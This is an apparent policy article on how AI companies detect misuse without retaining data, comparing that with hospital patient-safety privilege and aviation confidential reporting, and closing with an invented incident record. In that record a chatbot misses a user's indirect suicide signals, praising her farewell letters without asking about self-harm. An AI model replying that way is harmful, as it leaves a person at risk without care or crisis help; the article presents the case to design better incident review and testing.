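With these systems, someone still has to investigate, but that job moves to the customer. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says OpenAI's system detects abuse but isn't a forensic record, and that OpenAI holds the alert while the customer holds the case.

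### Who is left out

OpenAI and Anthropic announced these systems for businesses and for developers who use their models through an API. Private Safety Processing does not cover people on ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic already keeps conversations from its consumer plans. Most people who disclose distress to these companies' chatbots almost certainly use consumer plans, so the new systems do not change who can read what they write.

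Some patients could benefit indirectly. Abridge, which makes software that writes up medical appointments, is among the companies shaping Private Safety Processing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI lets customers with a healthcare agreement use the version with OpenAI's storage for protected health information, so a hospital's chatbot could use that version. If a wellness app used the version with customer storage, its users would have to trust the app's staff instead of OpenAI's. A small app may have nobody qualified to review a conversation about suicide.

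The systems are also designed to detect misuse by users, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords, rather than product failures, such as a chatbot missing signs that a user is suicidal. OpenAI could adapt the same design to detect such failures, but engineers would learn very little about how to fix the reply from an alert reading "self-harm, severe".

### Protected incident review in hospitals

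American hospitals can study their mistakes without giving the whole analysis to people who may sue them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets doctors and hospitals report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which are federally listed outside bodies that analyse reports from many providers.

The Act protects the material that providers assemble for these reports, and the analysis that follows, as "patient safety work product." A patient suing the hospital generally can't obtain this material or use it in court. In a criminal case, a judge can read it privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

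Courts can still obtain medical records, billing records and other original documents. A hospital can't protect a chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation, and the patient's lawyer can still question the nurses about what they saw. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a hospital use the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

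The evidence that this system has made patients safer is modest. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future incidents, but that is the hospitals' own opinion, not a count of injuries avoided. In the same office's 2012 study of a sample of Medicare patients, hospital staff had failed to report 86% of harmful events to their hospitals' incident systems, and legal protection doesn't help with mistakes that no one recognises or bothers to report.

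### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with contact details, so that an analyst can phone with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, keeps no copy, and publishes the report without identifying details.

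The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Investigators and courts can still use radar recordings, maintenance records and witness accounts.

NASA uses the reports to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about particular hazards, and some of those warnings have led to fixes. It is much harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved as flying became far safer after 1976. The reports also can't show how often failures happen, because filing them is voluntary.

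### When the investigator is also the defendant

Hospitals also have a conflict of interest when they review their own mistakes, because they may later be sued over them, so a chatbot company's conflict doesn't by itself make the medical model unsuitable. But a hospital patient has a legally required medical record, and often relatives or other doctors who saw what happened. In a chatbot case, the transcript, the classifier's scores and the records of staff arguments may exist only on the company's servers. If the company could label all of this "safety analysis", it could hide most of the evidence.

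The dispute over Tumbler Ridge shows where a law would have to draw the line between original records and later reviews. The victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that others overruled them. Staff made that decision while running the service, so records of it should count as original records, which a court can obtain. A privilege could reasonably cover a later review of why the decision went wrong, as long as the original messages, recommendations and dates remained available to the court.

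Aviation separates these roles more clearly. NASA does not employ or punish pilots, and its reporting system is meant for mistakes that did not end in an accident. A suicide after a chatbot's harmful replies is closer to a crash, which the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates. In a lawsuit for damages, no one may use the Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but the facts its investigators collect can still be disclosed.

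The National Transportation Safety Board's treatment of cockpit recordings is a good model for chatbot transcripts. Its investigators listen to everything, but the law bars the Board from publishing the audio and lets it publish only the parts of the written transcript relevant to the accident. A court can order more to be released to the parties in a lawsuit after a judge has reviewed it in private.

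A chatbot company could also bring in outsiders voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and safeguards. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The scheme covers models, not users' conversations, but the same arrangements could suit an incident investigation. The investigators would be more independent if someone other than the company chose and paid them.

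### A worked incident record

The following case is invented, and the record is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assumes a privilege modelled on the 2005 Act.

Nina, a 34-year-old teacher, uses a chatbot on a consumer plan. The company deletes conversations after 30 days. On 3 March she writes that everyone's life would be easier without her. On 11 March she asks for help finding a new home for her dog, and on 19 March she asks the chatbot to improve her farewell letters to her pupils. She never mentions suicide or a new job. The chatbot sympathises, drafts an advertisement for the dog and praises the letters. It never asks whether she is thinking of killing herself.

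Nina attempts suicide the next day and survives. On 30 March, three days before the company would have deleted the first conversation, she uses a button in the app to report what happened. She gives permission for an incident team to read those three conversations and no others. Her report pauses their deletion and opens this record:

| Field | Entry | Open to a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident code | A random number, linked to her account only in a separate locked file | Yes |
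| How the company learned of the failure | User's report, 30 March | Yes |
| System | Model version and safety settings on each date | Yes |
| Automatic signals | Self-harm scores of 0.22, 0.04 and 0.11; the threshold for a flag was 0.60; no safety summary | Yes |
| Decisions at the time | None, because no person saw the conversations | Yes |
| Permission | Three conversations, for incident review only | Yes |
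| Viewings | Who opened the transcript, when and why | Yes |
| Reviewers' finding | Indirect signs across several conversations; the chatbot neither asked about suicide nor offered crisis help | No |
| Probable cause and proposed fix | Software scored each conversation separately; let the model consider earlier signs | No |
| Deletion | The date for each copy, and any legal hold | Yes |

Only a clinician who works for the company and an investigator from an outside body may open the transcript, and each needs the other's approval. Engineers, managers and the company's lawyers have no access through the incident system. Nina can see the list of viewings in her account. A regulator could read the whole record, including the two privileged entries, but would need Nina's permission or a court order to read the transcript.

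The team then turns the failure into a test:

1. The two readers describe the pattern without quoting Nina. A user hints at being a burden, later gives away something they love, and later prepares farewells, without ever mentioning suicide.
2. A writer who has never seen the transcript uses the description to invent 40 sets of conversations. In one, a retired man gives away his boat and writes to his old crew. Software companies use a similar separation, called clean-room design, to recreate a program without copying its code.
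3. Software on the restricted system looks for any run of five words that also appears in Nina's transcript, and the writer changes every match. The two readers check that no one could recognise her from the story.
4. Engineers run the old model five times on each set. It fails to ask about suicide in 124 of 200 runs, so the test reproduces the problem. After the fix, the model fails in 18.
5. They also test 40 innocent versions, such as a family finding a home for a dog before moving abroad. The old model wrongly raised suicide in 2 of 200 runs, and the new one does so in 22.

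These figures are also invented, but a real team would face the same trade-off. The fix is probably worth making if the model asks gently, because a needless question may annoy someone who is emigrating, but failing to ask a necessary one could lead to a death. If the old model had passed the new tests, the readers would have had to search the transcript again for a detail they had left out.

The two readers lose access on 29 May, 60 days after the report. The company still has to preserve the transcript because Nina might sue, and American courts expect companies to keep evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It gives Nina a copy, passes an encrypted copy to an outside custodian and deletes its own. The custodian keeps the key and the transcript for two years after the attempt, California's usual time limit for personal injury claims, and then destroys both unless there is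 a legal hold. On 29 May, the company also deletes the file that links the incident code to Nina's account. It keeps the 40 invented sets of conversations and runs them on each new model before release.
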